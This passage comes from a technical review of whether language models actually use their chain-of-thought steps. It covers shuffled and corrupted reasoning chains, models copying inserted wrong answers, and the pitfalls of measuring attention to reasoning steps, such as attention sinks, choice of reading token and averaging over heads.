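Model size explains part of the disagreement, but the design of the test matters just as much. Liu found that Qwen2.5-7B copied an added wrong number only 9.5% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B between 4.5% and 31.7%. Garcia found that the same Qwen model followed a wrong answer line in 59% to 100% of cases. Liu's test left the correct answer in the chain just before the wrong one, while Garcia's replaced the correct answer line with a wrong one, although the calculation above it may still have shown the right result. A model that usually picks the correct answer when the chain states both may still repeat a wrong answer when it is the only one stated, even if the arithmetic contradicts it.

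Even Liu's larger Qwen model depended on the correct answer appearing in the chain. Its accuracy was 95% when the answer was the only correct number and 1% when every number was wrong. Llama-3.1-8B was less dependent on the answer, since correct intermediate numbers raised its accuracy by almost 20 points.

Letting a model write before it answers can reverse a result. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning of R1-trained models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, then let them finish reasoning and write out an answer. On GSM8K, 55% to 78% of runs reached a wrong conclusion in the reasoning but gave the correct final answer. By contrast, the 7-billion-parameter R1 model in Garcia's experiment followed a wrong answer line 98% of the time.

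Phan and colleagues argue that their models silently detect the inserted errors. The models still recovered when the researchers hid the question, so they were not simply solving the problem again. However, they could have recalculated from numbers in the chain while writing the answer. They also rarely corrected their own errors. The 8-billion-parameter model reached a wrong conclusion of its own on 17.5% of GSM8K problems and corrected about a ninth of those. The lower correction rate is unsurprising, since the researchers could insert errors into problems the model found easy, while its own errors tend to come from problems it finds hard.

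Models also have more difficulty rejecting a false answer if it is nearly right. In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) changed single digits in the results of long calculations and showed the altered reasoning to several large models. On six word problems with very large numbers, the scores for DeepSeek-R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao correspond to adopting the altered digit every time, and o3-mini's to never adopting it. Six problems are too few to rank the models, but enough to show that size alone does not protect a model from this error. In separate arithmetic tests, models detected larger discrepancies more often, which fits the failure of the decoy 123.

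The type of task matters too, though it is less clear why. Liu predicted that models would lose their robustness to shuffling when there was no number to copy, and tested this on two sets of logic puzzles with three lettered options, where guessing would score 33.3%. On one set, shuffling lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy from 89.5% to 39.5% and Llama-3.2-1B's from 43.1% to 9.2%. On the other, which requires tracking objects as people exchange them, Qwen fell from 88.7% to 58.5% and Llama from 71.9% to 35.9%.

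These drops fit the prediction, but letters and words can also be copied. In Garcia's tests on commonsense questions with answers such as "grateful", Qwen2.5-3B followed a wrong answer 76% of the time. Wang and Wei's models also answered with letters, and shuffling the sentences barely affected them. The puzzles may depend more on order. A sentence saying that Alice has the red ball is true only until the next exchange, so a shuffled chain no longer shows who has it at the end. A keep-end shuffle of the puzzle chains would help separate these explanations, but Liu reports only full shuffles for the puzzles.

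### A procedure for separating the two

These steps turn the results into a test that an experimenter can run before drawing conclusions from shuffled reasoning chains. Each step requires an immediate answer and a score measured without a chain.

1. **Find every statement of the answer.** A search for "11" would miss "eleven". *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) divides each chain into ten segments and has a second model find the earliest one that states the complete correct answer. The instructions forbid that model from solving the problem or inferring an answer that the text does not state. Indirect comments count as well. To build chains that imply an answer without giving it, *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* also cuts remarks such as "This is implausible because", which give away the verdict early.

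2. **Cross the order of the steps with the visibility of the answer.** This takes four conditions: ordered and shuffled chains, each with the answer visible and hidden. The experimenter should try plain deletion and at least two placeholders, and discard any placeholder that produces strange output on ordered chains. Hiding the last intermediate result as well (the 18 in the school chain) forces the model to do more than one operation. If shuffling lowers accuracy only when the answer is visible, the model was probably relying on the answer's position.

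3. **Fix the answer in last place, then move it.** The experimenter compares a full shuffle with a keep-end shuffle, then places the answer step at the start, at the end and at several points between, with fresh random orders of the other steps each time. Any loss that remains under the keep-end shuffle points to the order of the other steps.

4. **Insert a wrong answer.** One version replaces the correct answer and another adds the wrong one after it, because models can respond very differently to the two. The wrong answer should be plausible and differ between problems. The experimenter records how often the model gives that exact answer, and repeats the test with a bare number to measure the effect of the wording.

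5. **Repeat the test on a task with no copyable answer.** Switching from numbers to letters is not enough. Programming problems such as those in CodeElo are suitable once the experimenter has removed any complete draft of the program from the chain. Another option is to ask a new question about the same chain, such as how many balls the school would have to buy if it owned 9. The chain never states that answer, 9, as the number to buy, but a model that uses the 18 balls from sentence 4 can work it out in one step.

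## How to measure attention to the reasoning steps

Once the real and altered chains are ready, measuring attention takes one run of the model for each version. The model receives the question, the chain and the answer prefix, and the experimenter saves the attention weights at the position where the model produces its answer. This position is the reading token, $r$. For head $h$ in layer $l$, the chain's attention share is the sum of the weights from the reading token to every token $j$ in the chain, and the attention gap is the difference between the two versions:

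$$A^{l,h} = \sum_{j \in \text{chain}} a^{l,h}_{rj}, \qquad G^{l,h} = A^{l,h}_{\text{real}} - A^{l,h}_{\text{shuffled}}$$

If the school chain receives 28% of a head's attention in its real order and 23% after a shuffle, the gap is 5 percentage points. When a chain is shuffled several times, the shuffled value is the mean across the shuffles.

Averaging $G$ over all heads and layers gives one number per problem. Because $G$ is a difference, averaging before or after subtracting gives the same result. This isn't true of ratios, which also become unstable when the denominator is small. The "attention drop" in Basu and Chakraborty's test is probably a ratio. It was −2% for one set of shuffled chains, and a sum of attention weights can't be negative, so their 15 gaps are on a different scale from $G$.

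### The reading token

A language model predicts each token at the position just before it. After the prefix "Thus, the answer is", the model predicts the first token of its answer at the word "is", so attention should be measured from there. Basu and Chakraborty measured attention from "the final-answer token", which could mean "is" or the answer itself. By the time the model processes the answer token "11", it has already chosen that answer. Some attention heads match repeated tokens, so at that position they may attend to the 11 in sentence 5 even if that sentence played no part in the choice.

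Many answers have more than one token. Qwen models, for example, split 11 into two digits, which gives two possible reading tokens. The first gives a cleaner measurement, because the model can base the second digit partly on the first.

Another option is to average attention over every token of a written-out answer, as Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) did in *From Reasoning to Answer*. This average reflects how the model writes up its solution as well as how it arrives at the result. The answer's tokens also attend heavily to earlier parts of the answer, which lowers the reasoning chain's share. Shares measured this way are not comparable with those from a forced short answer.

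Measuring attention from a single token also misses anything the model read earlier and passed along. In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) showed models 20 to 60 letters, one per turn, and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. When the models reasoned before answering, letters from all parts of the sequence influenced the answer almost equally. Yet attention from the answer position to the letters stayed concentrated on the first and last ones. In the chains Xue and colleagues inspected, the models had written down running counts, and the answer position attended partly to those counts.

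In the school problem, the reading token might likewise attend only to sentence 5, although the model took the 18 in that sentence from sentence 4. To detect this, the experimenter also has to record attention between the sentences.

### Attention sinks

Many heads attend heavily to the first token of the text, which is often a meaningless marker that opens every input. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) defines a sink as a token that receives much attention but carries little information. In LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token often receives the largest weight in 98% of heads. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that this token receives 20% to 50% of all attention in some cases.

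Sinks arise partly because the softmax forces a head's attention weights to add up to 1, even when no token is relevant. The first token is a convenient place for this weight because every later position can attend to it, and *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) adds that the first token never takes in information from other tokens. Its value vector is often small, according to *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), so even a large weight may add little to the head's output.

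The sink limits the chain's share, since a head that gives the sink 70% has only 30% left for everything else. The experimenter can remove the sink and rescale the remaining weights so that they add up to 1 again:

$$\tilde{A}^{l,h} = \frac{A^{l,h}}{1 - a^{l,h}_{r,\text{sink}}}$$

Two invented heads show how much this can change the result.

| | Real: sink | Real: chain | Shuffled: sink | Shuffled: chain | Gap | Gap after rescaling |
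|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 60% | 20% | 64% | 18% | 2 points | 0 points |
| Head B | 10% | 40% | 80% | 10% | 30 points | −6 points |

In head A, the chain gets half of the attention outside the sink in both versions, so the gap comes entirely from a slightly larger sink, and rescaling removes it. In head B, shuffling removes almost all of the head's attention to the chain. The test is meant to find this kind of change, but rescaling makes the drop look like an increase. Reporting the raw share, the rescaled share and the sink's weight avoids both mistakes.

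The experimenter has to rescale each head separately, because the size of the sink varies. In Llama3-8B-Instruct, for example, *Surgery* (2026) reports a strong sink in the first head of layer 32 and a weak one in the first head of layer 1. Rescaling also magnifies noise in heads that attend to almost nothing besides the sink. If the sink receives 98% of a head's attention and the chain 1%, the chain's rescaled share is 50%, and a half-point change in its raw share becomes a change of about 25 points. A sensible rule is to leave out heads with less than, say, 5% of their attention outside the sink. Sinks can also form at other positions, so the experimenter should look for one inside the chain, where a shuffle would move it.

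Removing the sink assumes that it contributes nothing to the output, which is only roughly true. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that the sink's value vector tends to point away from those of content tokens. When *Contribution Weights* (2026) set this vector to zero in most layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the small outputs of some heads moved toward the direction of the content, so the sink had been keeping them away from it. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work arguing that the sink also carries information about the whole input.

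Comparing raw shares between models is even riskier. Some newer designs multiply each head's output by a learned gate, which greatly reduces attention to the first token, according to *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026). The chain could therefore receive a larger share in a gated model simply because the first token receives less.

### Correcting for length

Dividing a text's share of attention by its number of tokens makes texts of different lengths fairly comparable. For example, Basu and Chakraborty measured 29% of attention going to the chain and 71% to the question, using 15 GSM8K problems and a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs. If the chain had 200 tokens and the question 100, the chain would have received 29 / 200 = 0.145% per token and the question 71 / 100 = 0.71%, nearly five times as much.

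The two figures also add up to 100%, with no separate share for a sink. Either the researchers removed the first token and rescaled the rest, or they counted it as part of the question. If they counted it, a sink of 40% would leave 31% for the question's other 99 tokens, or 0.31% per token, which is only about twice the chain's average.

Shuffling doesn't change the chain's length, so correcting for length matters mainly when the experimenter compares the chain with the question, one model or task with another, or sentences of different lengths within a chain. But a long sentence with one important number can have low average attention because most of its words receive little, so it is useful to report the sentence's total attention as well.

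### A gap without any reading of the reasoning

The answer's position alone can produce a gap, even with the right reading token and a correction for the sink. For example, a head might favor a statement of the answer, especially at the end of the text, and treat all other sentences alike. The table shows such a head's attention to the five sentences of the school chain.

| Sentence | Real order | Full shuffle (3, 5, 1, 4, 2) | Keep-end shuffle (3, 1, 4, 2, 5) |
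|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 4% | 5% | 4% |
| 3 | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 4 | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 5 (states the answer) | 12% | 6% | 12% |
| Whole chain | 28% | 23% | 28% |

The full shuffle produces a gap of 5 points because sentence 5 loses 6 points when it moves to second place and sentence 2 gains 1 point when it moves to the end. The lost attention goes to the question, the prefix or the sink. The head's attention depends on the answer statement and its location, not on the calculations in sentences 1 to 4 or whether they lead to 11.

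A keep-end shuffle exposes the problem because sentence 5 stays in place and the gap disappears. A per-sentence measure exposes it even without a second kind of shuffle. For each sentence $s$, the experimenter follows the same words from one version to the other:

$$g_s = \sum_{j \in s} a_{rj}^{\text{real}} - \sum_{j \in s} a_{rj}^{\text{shuffled}}, \qquad G = \sum_s g_s$$

Here $g_5$ is +6, $g_2$ is −1 and the other three are 0. If the head tracked how the steps build on one another, we would expect nonzero values for the other sentences too, such as sentence 4, which supplies the 18. The per-sentence values can also reveal changes that cancel out in $G$. If one sentence gains 3 points and another loses 3, $G$ is zero even though the pattern has changed.

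A head can produce this kind of artifact with two independent preferences, one for answer statements and one for whatever comes last, even if it has no special preference for answers at the end. The two preferences multiply because the softmax turns sums of scores into products of weights. Suppose each sentence usually gets 4% of the weight, but the head doubles that for an answer statement and multiplies it by 1.5 for whatever comes last. An answer at the end gets 4% × 2 × 1.5 = 12%, and the other four sentences get 4% each, for a total of 28%. After the shuffle, the answer gets 8%, the new last sentence gets 6% and the other three get 4% each, for a total of 26%. The gap is 2 points, ignoring the small adjustment that keeps all the weights adding up to 1.

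A gap that remains under a keep-end shuffle is better evidence that the order of the other steps affects the head's attention. Unequal sentence lengths can still cause a small gap. If the head favors recent text, moving a long sentence toward the end puts more tokens where the attention weights are higher. Comparing several random orders shows whether the gap depends on where the long sentences are.

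### From answer to reasoning in distilled R1 models

Zhang and colleagues measured attention in three models trained on R1's outputs, two built on Qwen (1.5 and 7 billion parameters) and one on Llama (8 billion). For each model, they used 100 responses to math problems from MATH-500 and 100 to everyday requests from WildBench. They divided each text into the first token, the question with its instructions, the reasoning, the two markers around the reasoning, and the answer. They then averaged the attention from all answer tokens over every layer and head.

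The answers attended substantially to the reasoning, though less than to earlier parts of the answer. The question received relatively little attention, which the researchers attribute partly to its short length and distance from the answer. The first token still acted as an attention sink. The markers around the reasoning received almost no attention, so they probably mark boundaries rather than store a summary of the chain.

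Attention to the reasoning varied widely between heads, which can't be seen from the average. In each model, the ten heads that put the largest share of their attention on the reasoning were mostly in the middle layers (8–16 in the Llama model, 14–22 in the larger Qwen model and 12–20 in the smaller one). Zhang and colleagues call them reasoning-focus heads. Eight of the top ten were the same on MATH-500 and WildBench.

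Some heads in the earliest layers also put most of their attention on the reasoning, but only because it was long. They spread their attention almost evenly over the preceding text. Ranking heads by attention per token would make such heads easier to recognize.

The middle-layer heads attended to the start of the reasoning while the model wrote the start of its answer, and their attention moved forward through the reasoning as the answer progressed. It often stopped near words such as "wait", where the model had finished a solution and begun to check it. The researchers conclude that these heads closely track the reasoning. Attention that simply moved forward at a steady pace would produce a similar pattern, but that would not explain the stops near "wait".

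Shuffling the chain could distinguish these explanations. The experimenter would place the original answer after the shuffled reasoning and record attention as the model reads the answer. If a head follows content, its path should jump to each matching sentence's new location, but if it follows position, the path should stay diagonal.

### Heads that pick out particular sentences

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, looked at attention between the sentences of a chain, and so at the writing stage, not the readout. They studied 20 responses to hard math problems from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's outputs. For each head, they averaged the attention weights between every pair of sentences. They then calculated how much attention each sentence $t$ received from later sentences $s$:

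$$M_{st} = \frac{1}{n_s n_t} \sum_{i \in s} \sum_{j \in t} a_{ij}, \qquad b_t = \operatorname*{mean}_{s \ge t+4} M_{st}$$

Here $n_s$ and $n_t$ are the numbers of tokens in the two sentences, so the measure already corrects for length. It leaves out pairs less than four sentences apart, because nearby sentences attend to each other anyway.

Some heads spread their attention widely, while others concentrated it on a few sentences. Bogdan and colleagues called the second kind receiver heads and identified them by the kurtosis of the $b_t$ values, which is high when a few values lie far from the rest. The same heads tended to have high kurtosis in both halves of the problems, with a correlation of 0.67 between the two sets of scores.

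The 16 strongest receiver heads also tended to attend to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60. The correlation for randomly chosen heads was 0.45, so much of this overlap may reflect something that affects all heads, such as a sentence's position. Receiver heads attended most to sentences that made a plan, expressed doubt or checked earlier work, and little to calculations. In a chain that consists entirely of calculations, like the school example, these heads might single out few sentences.

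A sentence's position affects $b_t$ in two opposing ways. Later sentences share attention with more earlier text, which lowers their scores. They are also closer to the sentences that follow, which raises their scores. Bogdan and colleagues found no sign that this invalidated their results, but position matters more in a shuffled-chain test because shuffling moves the sentences. A change in $b_t$ after one shuffle could come from either effect. Placing each sentence in several positions shows how large these effects are.

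It is uncertain whether reasoning training produces receiver heads. The sentences these heads attended to most received 1.8 times as much attention in the reasoning model as in a base version of Qwen given the same chains. Tests with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model showed no such difference.

Nie, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *ATTNPO*, instead looked for heads that attend selectively to reasoning steps while the model writes its solution. They used the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen models distilled from R1. They had three large language models label each step in a chain as necessary or redundant, and kept only the steps on which all three agreed. For each head, they divided the total attention from the written solution to a step by the step's length. A head scored well if necessary steps received more attention per token than redundant steps in the same chain.

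The best head ranked 95% of these pairs correctly in the smaller model and 96% in the larger one, while most heads did no better than chance. Combining a few good heads improved the ranking slightly, but adding more soon stopped helping or made it worse. Redundant steps are often checks that the model adds after it has found an answer, so a head that favors early steps could also do well on this test. Comparing steps from similar positions would show how much of the 96% comes from the steps' content.

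### Why averages over heads hide these patterns

The 14-billion-parameter model has 1,920 heads, so an average over all of them can hide a large change in a few. If shuffling lowered the chain's share by 30 points in 16 heads and changed nothing in the others, the average gap would be only 16 × 30 / 1,920 = 0.25 points. Increases in other heads would make it smaller still. Heads also do different things. *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention* (2026) studied Qwen3-8B, one of the models in the 2026 attention test, and identified heads in which tokens attend almost only to themselves, heads that gather information from one earlier token, and heads that copy spans of text. An average over heads with such different functions has no clear meaning.

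Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the 1.5-billion-parameter model simplified an algebraic expression and wrongly dropped the constant −24. Its chain contained the unexplained statement "C is 0". Attention from this statement, averaged over all heads, went mostly to nearby words, but head 2 in layer 16 gave about five times the average weight to an earlier remark that the cubic term was zero and could be ignored. The model had apparently confused the constant with the cubic term. The ten reasoning-focus heads together also attended to the correct −24, so attention to the right information did not prevent the mistake.

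Nie and colleagues also selected head 2 in layer 16 of this model, using a very different criterion. If both papers number the heads the same way, this agreement makes the head a good candidate for further tests.

When an experimenter keeps hundreds of heads separate, some will show large gaps by chance, and reporting the average of only those heads will overstate the effect. Xue and colleagues avoided this by choosing their heads on separate data and using the same heads in both conditions. A shuffled-chain test can do the same by selecting heads on one set of intact chains and measuring gaps on another. The choice of layers also matters, because some models use full attention in only some of their layers. Xue and colleagues recorded just five layers in each of their Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models, so they would have missed a selective head in any other layer.

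Nie and colleagues have already published three candidate heads (4, 7 and 22 in layer 22) for the 7-billion-parameter R1 model in Basu and Chakraborty's test. They chose these heads while the model wrote full solutions to fairly easy problems. Anyone using them with a forced short answer should first check that they still attend more to necessary steps at that reading token.

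## Why an attention weight does not show that a step was used

Suppose a head gives half of its attention to sentence 4 of the school chain ("The teams need 9 × 2 = 18 balls") when the model answers, and only a tenth after a keep-end shuffle. These weights would not show that the model used the 18 to calculate 11, because an attention weight describes only one stage of a long computation. Depending on what happens before and after that stage, the answer can rely little on a sentence with a large weight and heavily on one with a small weight.

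### Weights multiply vectors of different lengths

A head's output depends on the value vectors as well as the weights. Let $f_j$ be token $j$'s value vector after the model has multiplied it by the head's output matrix. At the reading token $r$, the head adds the following sum to the residual stream:

$$\sum_j a_{rj} f_j, \qquad \text{size of token } j\text{'s contribution} = a_{rj}\,\lVert f_j \rVert$$

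Here $\lVert f_j \rVert$ is the length of the vector. A token with a weight of 0.9 and a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.09. A token with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 5 contributes 0.5, more than five times as much, although ranking by weight would place it well below the first token.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured these lengths in BERT, an early language model with 144 heads. The lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66 in the head where they varied most. The marker that separates two passages received very large weights but contributed little, because its vectors tended to be short where its weights were large (rank correlation of −0.69). The pattern was weaker for commas and periods. A head that attends to the period at the end of a reasoning step may therefore take little from it, but this needs checking in current models.

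The researchers also tested the measure on translation, where people can mark which German word corresponds to each English one. Choosing the German word with the largest weight gave an error rate of 29.8% in the best layer, and choosing the one with the largest contribution gave 25.0%. Averaged over all layers, the rates were 68.5% and 60.4%, so using contributions reduced the errors but left most layers hard to interpret.

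Vectors also have directions, and two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel. To score a whole step $s$, the experimenter should therefore add its vectors before measuring the length:

$$C_s = \Big\lVert \sum_{j \in s} a_{rj} f_j \Big\rVert$$

### Later layers may not use what a head adds

Even a large contribution affects the answer only if something later in the network responds to it. One head might bring the 18 from sentence 4 to the reading token while another brings the 11 from sentence 5. If the later layers respond only to the 11, the first head has no effect on the answer, however much attention it gave to sentence 4. A later layer can also add a vector that cancels the first head's contribution.

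In *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), Serrano and Smith tested how often high-weight text affects a model's decision. Their main models classified reviews and questions by giving each sentence a weight and combining the sentences according to those weights. Serrano and Smith set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the others and checked whether the classification changed, then did the same with the weight of a randomly chosen sentence.

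In 84% to 90% of the documents, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the classification. In another 8% to 12%, removing the sentence with the most attention changed it but the other removal did not, and the reverse was rarer. Attention therefore carried some information about importance, but the sentence with the most attention was usually dispensable.

Repetition probably explains part of this result. If three sentences in a question are about football, a classifier can still label the question "sports" after any one of them is removed. A removal test can therefore miss real use, because the classifier may have used all three sentences without needing any particular one. Reasoning chains often repeat their results too.

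### Tokens carry content from other tokens

By the middle layers, the vector at a token's position holds much more than that token. For example, earlier layers may have added the 9 teams from sentence 3 or the 7 balls from the question to the vector at the 18 in sentence 4. Attention to sentence 4 could therefore bring in the 7 but not the 18. A model can also use sentence 4 without attending to it from the reading token, if earlier layers have already copied its content into the vectors at sentence 5.

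Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, showed how quickly this mixing weakens the link between a word's attention weight and its importance to the prediction. They trained a small six-layer model to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the verb should be singular because "key" is singular. They blanked out each word in turn, measured the effect on the prediction, and compared these effects with three attention measures.

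| Correlation with the effect of blanking out a word | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Attention rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Attention flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Raw attention was informative in the first layer and nearly useless in the next three. Rollout and flow are the researchers' corrections, which trace attention back through the layers to the original words. Rollout averages the heads in each layer into one matrix $W_l$, mixes it equally with the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual stream, and multiplies the layers together:

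$$A_l = 0.5\,W_l + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = A_L \cdots A_2 A_1$$

Suppose that in layer 1, sentence 5 gives 60% of its attention to sentence 4 and 40% to itself, while the reading token attends only to itself. In layer 2, the reading token gives 80% to sentence 5 and 20% to itself. The reading token's raw weight on sentence 4 is therefore 0 in both layers. Rollout gives sentence 4 a score of (0.5 × 0.8) × (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.12, because some of sentence 4's content may have reached the reading token through sentence 5. Flow uses the same connections but treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe, and calculates how much could pass from each word to the reading token.

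Neither rollout nor flow fully solves the problem. Both ignore the value vectors and assume that attention and the residual stream matter equally. Abnar and Zuidema's main model could attend in both directions, but chatbots attend only backward, and in such models the scores are biased toward the start of the text unless the experimenter corrects for this. On a pretrained model that classified film reviews, the correlation with another measure of importance was 0.09 for raw attention in the last layer, and only 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. Researchers still use rollout, but *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) cautions that it describes how attention weights propagate and does not exactly describe how the model's internal states change.

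### Weights have to add up to one

The chain's attention share can fall even if its tokens' scores stay the same, because each token's weight is its exponentiated score divided by the total for all tokens. If the chain's exponentiated scores add up to 28 and the total is 100, the chain's share is 28%. Suppose that after the shuffle, the chain's scores are unchanged, but the score of one token in the question rises enough to add 22 to the total. The chain's share then falls by 5 points, to 28/122 = 23%.

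The ratio of two weights helps locate such a change because it depends only on those two tokens' scores:

$$\frac{a_{rj}}{a_{rk}} = e^{\,s_{rj} - s_{rk}}$$

In this example, the attention weights on the chain's tokens keep the same ratios to one another and to the weights on almost everything outside the chain. Only their ratios to the weight on the one question token change, so that token is the source of the gap. The head takes less from the chain after the shuffle, even though the chain's sentences have not become less relevant to it.

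Xue and colleagues observed a similar fall when they had models play ten letter-counting games in one conversation. The share of attention on the current game's letters fell by about 15%, from 4.45% in the first three games to 3.79% in the last three. By then, the conversation was several times longer, so attention was divided among many more tokens. If it had spread evenly over the text, the letters' share would have fallen much further. The letters therefore received more attention relative to their share of the text in the later games.

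### The debate over attention as explanation

Researchers were already arguing over these problems in 2019, before chatbots based on large language models became common. Many language systems of the 2010s added a single layer of attention to a recurrent network, which processes text word by word. Researchers often published heat maps of the attention weights to show which words had led to a prediction.

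In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights agree with other measures of importance and whether moving the attention changes the prediction. Both should hold if attention maps are faithful. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and a gradient measure was about 0.37. It was about 0.65 for a simpler model that did not mix information between words, which suggests that mixing largely caused the disagreement.

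The second test was a search for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the model's own but left its prediction almost unchanged. The search often succeeded. In one negative review, the model's attention fell heavily on "waste" in the phrase "what a waste of time", but moving the attention to "was" gave the same prediction. There were exceptions, such as a model that identified diabetes from hospital records. A few words gave strong evidence, and moving attention away from them did change the result.

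A few months later, Serrano and Smith reached a similar conclusion by removing words or sentences in order of importance until the classification changed. In ten of the 16 models that mixed information between words, ranking by gradients required fewer removals than ranking by attention for more than half of the documents. In models without this mixing, ranking by attention worked about as well as ranking by gradients or better.

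Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the evidence on correlations but disputed the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights for each text separately, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a prediction can have several valid explanations, so finding other weights does not make the original explanation false. Some of the tasks hardly needed attention. On news articles, a model with equal weights on every word scored 0.960 out of 1, compared with 0.964 for learned attention.

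To make the test fairer, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete models to match the original models' predictions while using different attention weights. They succeeded on several tasks, which supports Jain and Wallace. But when they used the weights to guide a simpler model that saw each word in isolation, the original weights worked much better than the alternative ones. On film reviews, the simpler model scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones. The original weights therefore held information about which words mattered.

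Wiegreffe and Pinter also distinguished a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a reader, from a faithful one, which describes how the model reached its prediction. They cautioned against treating attention as the one faithful explanation. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) added that the negative results came mostly from text classification, where attention barely affected performance, and might not apply to tasks such as translation. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questioned the purpose of the debate and argued that anyone who wants to know which words mattered should use methods designed to measure that.

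Both sides' arguments apply to the shuffled-chain test. The objection about unnecessary attention is weaker here, because only attention moves information between positions in a modern language model. The mixing problem is worse, because these models have dozens of layers of attention instead of one.

### Attention and importance in reasoning models

Some recent work still treats attention as a measure of importance. *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (2025) weights each reasoning step by the answer's average attention to it across all layers and heads, to reduce the influence of redundant steps. This may work as a rough filter, but a low weight does not show that a step was redundant.

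Bogdan and colleagues compared attention with a more direct measure of each sentence's importance. They had a model rewrite its chain 100 times from each sentence onward and estimated how much that sentence affected what came later. This effect had a correlation of only 0.22 with the attention from receiver heads, so attention left most of the variation in importance unexplained. The weak correlation does not by itself prove that attention is misleading, because the rewriting measure is noisy and includes indirect effects.

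The study also shows that a step's importance depends on how it is measured. When the researchers interrupted the chain and forced an answer, calculations changed the answer most. When they let the model rewrite the rest of the chain, plans and expressions of doubt mattered more. Receiver heads attend mainly to plans and doubts, so their attention may be a poor guide to which steps the model uses when it needs a number for its answer.

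Other methods identify important steps without attention weights. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, trained classifiers to predict a step's importance and found that the model's activations were more informative than the text. The activations encoded a step's importance even before the model wrote any later steps that could attend to it. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, estimated each step's effect on the probability of later text without using the model's internals. Across four reasoning models, their scores matched the models' behavior better than scores from alternative methods did.

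### Even use of evidence with uneven attention

The letter-counting experiment by Xue and colleagues is the clearest case in which a model's attention to evidence does not match its use of that evidence. In the basic version, each sequence had 40 letters, 22 of one target letter and 18 of the other. The researchers ran each sequence twice from the same history, once asking for an immediate answer and once letting the model reason first. They used 200 sequences in each of seven conditions, which varied the length, the size of the majority and whether irrelevant letters were present.

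To measure how much each position influenced the answer, they fitted a regression:

$$y_t = b + \sum_{i=1}^{T} w_i x_{ti} + \varepsilon_t$$

For sequence $t$ of length $T$, $y_t$ is the difference between the model's scores for the two possible answers. The value $x_{ti}$ is +1 if the letter at position $i$ is one target, −1 if it is the other and 0 if it is neither. The constant $b$ is any general preference for one answer, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the error. The coefficient $w_i$ is the influence of position $i$, not an attention weight. Since every letter counts once, a model that counts correctly should have the same $w_i$ at every position.

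When the models answered immediately, the last letters had far more influence than the middle ones. On a score that penalizes confident errors, the average result was worse than guessing in five of the seven conditions. Reasoning improved the score at every length and size of majority, and made the letters' influence nearly equal across positions. These are averages over seven models.

The researchers recorded attention in five layers of each of four models. With or without reasoning, attention from the answer position peaked weakly at the first letter and strongly at the last. This attention alone would suggest that the models still neglected the middle of the sequence after reasoning.

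The running counts that the models wrote in their chains can explain the difference. If a chain ends with "E: 22, H: 18", the answer position can attend to those two numbers and not to the letters. Each letter still affects the answer because it changed one of the counts by one.

The mismatch between influence and attention is better established than this explanation. Xue and colleagues selected their example chains and did not test whether changing a written count would change the answer. The models might also have formed a count before they started reasoning, and the reasoning might only have made it easier to use. Xue and colleagues propose settling the question by altering the written counts or blocking attention to them.

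### What an attention gap can support

A gap that remains after controlling for the attention sink and the answer's position shows that shuffling changed how the measured heads distribute their attention. This finding about the model's internals does not require any claim about how the model reached its answer.

A gap can also narrow the search for heads and steps that matter. Bogdan and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter model has 1,920 heads, and its chains averaged 144 sentences, so an average chain has about 276,000 combinations of head and sentence. Testing each combination separately would be impractical, but a single run records the attention for all of them. The experimenter can use the gaps to choose a short list and test only those combinations, along with some random ones for comparison. This search will miss heads that matter but show no gap.

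An experimenter can use a gap to predict the effect of an intervention. If a head attends strongly to sentence 4 only when the chain is in order, the experimenter might predict that blocking this attention will make 11 less likely on the ordered chain, and that blocking the same head's attention to sentence 2 will have less effect. Replacing the internal representation of the 18 with that of a 20 should push the answer from 11 toward 13, unless the model copies the 11 from sentence 5. If these predictions fail, the model probably did not get its answer through the head's attention to sentence 4, even if the gap is large.

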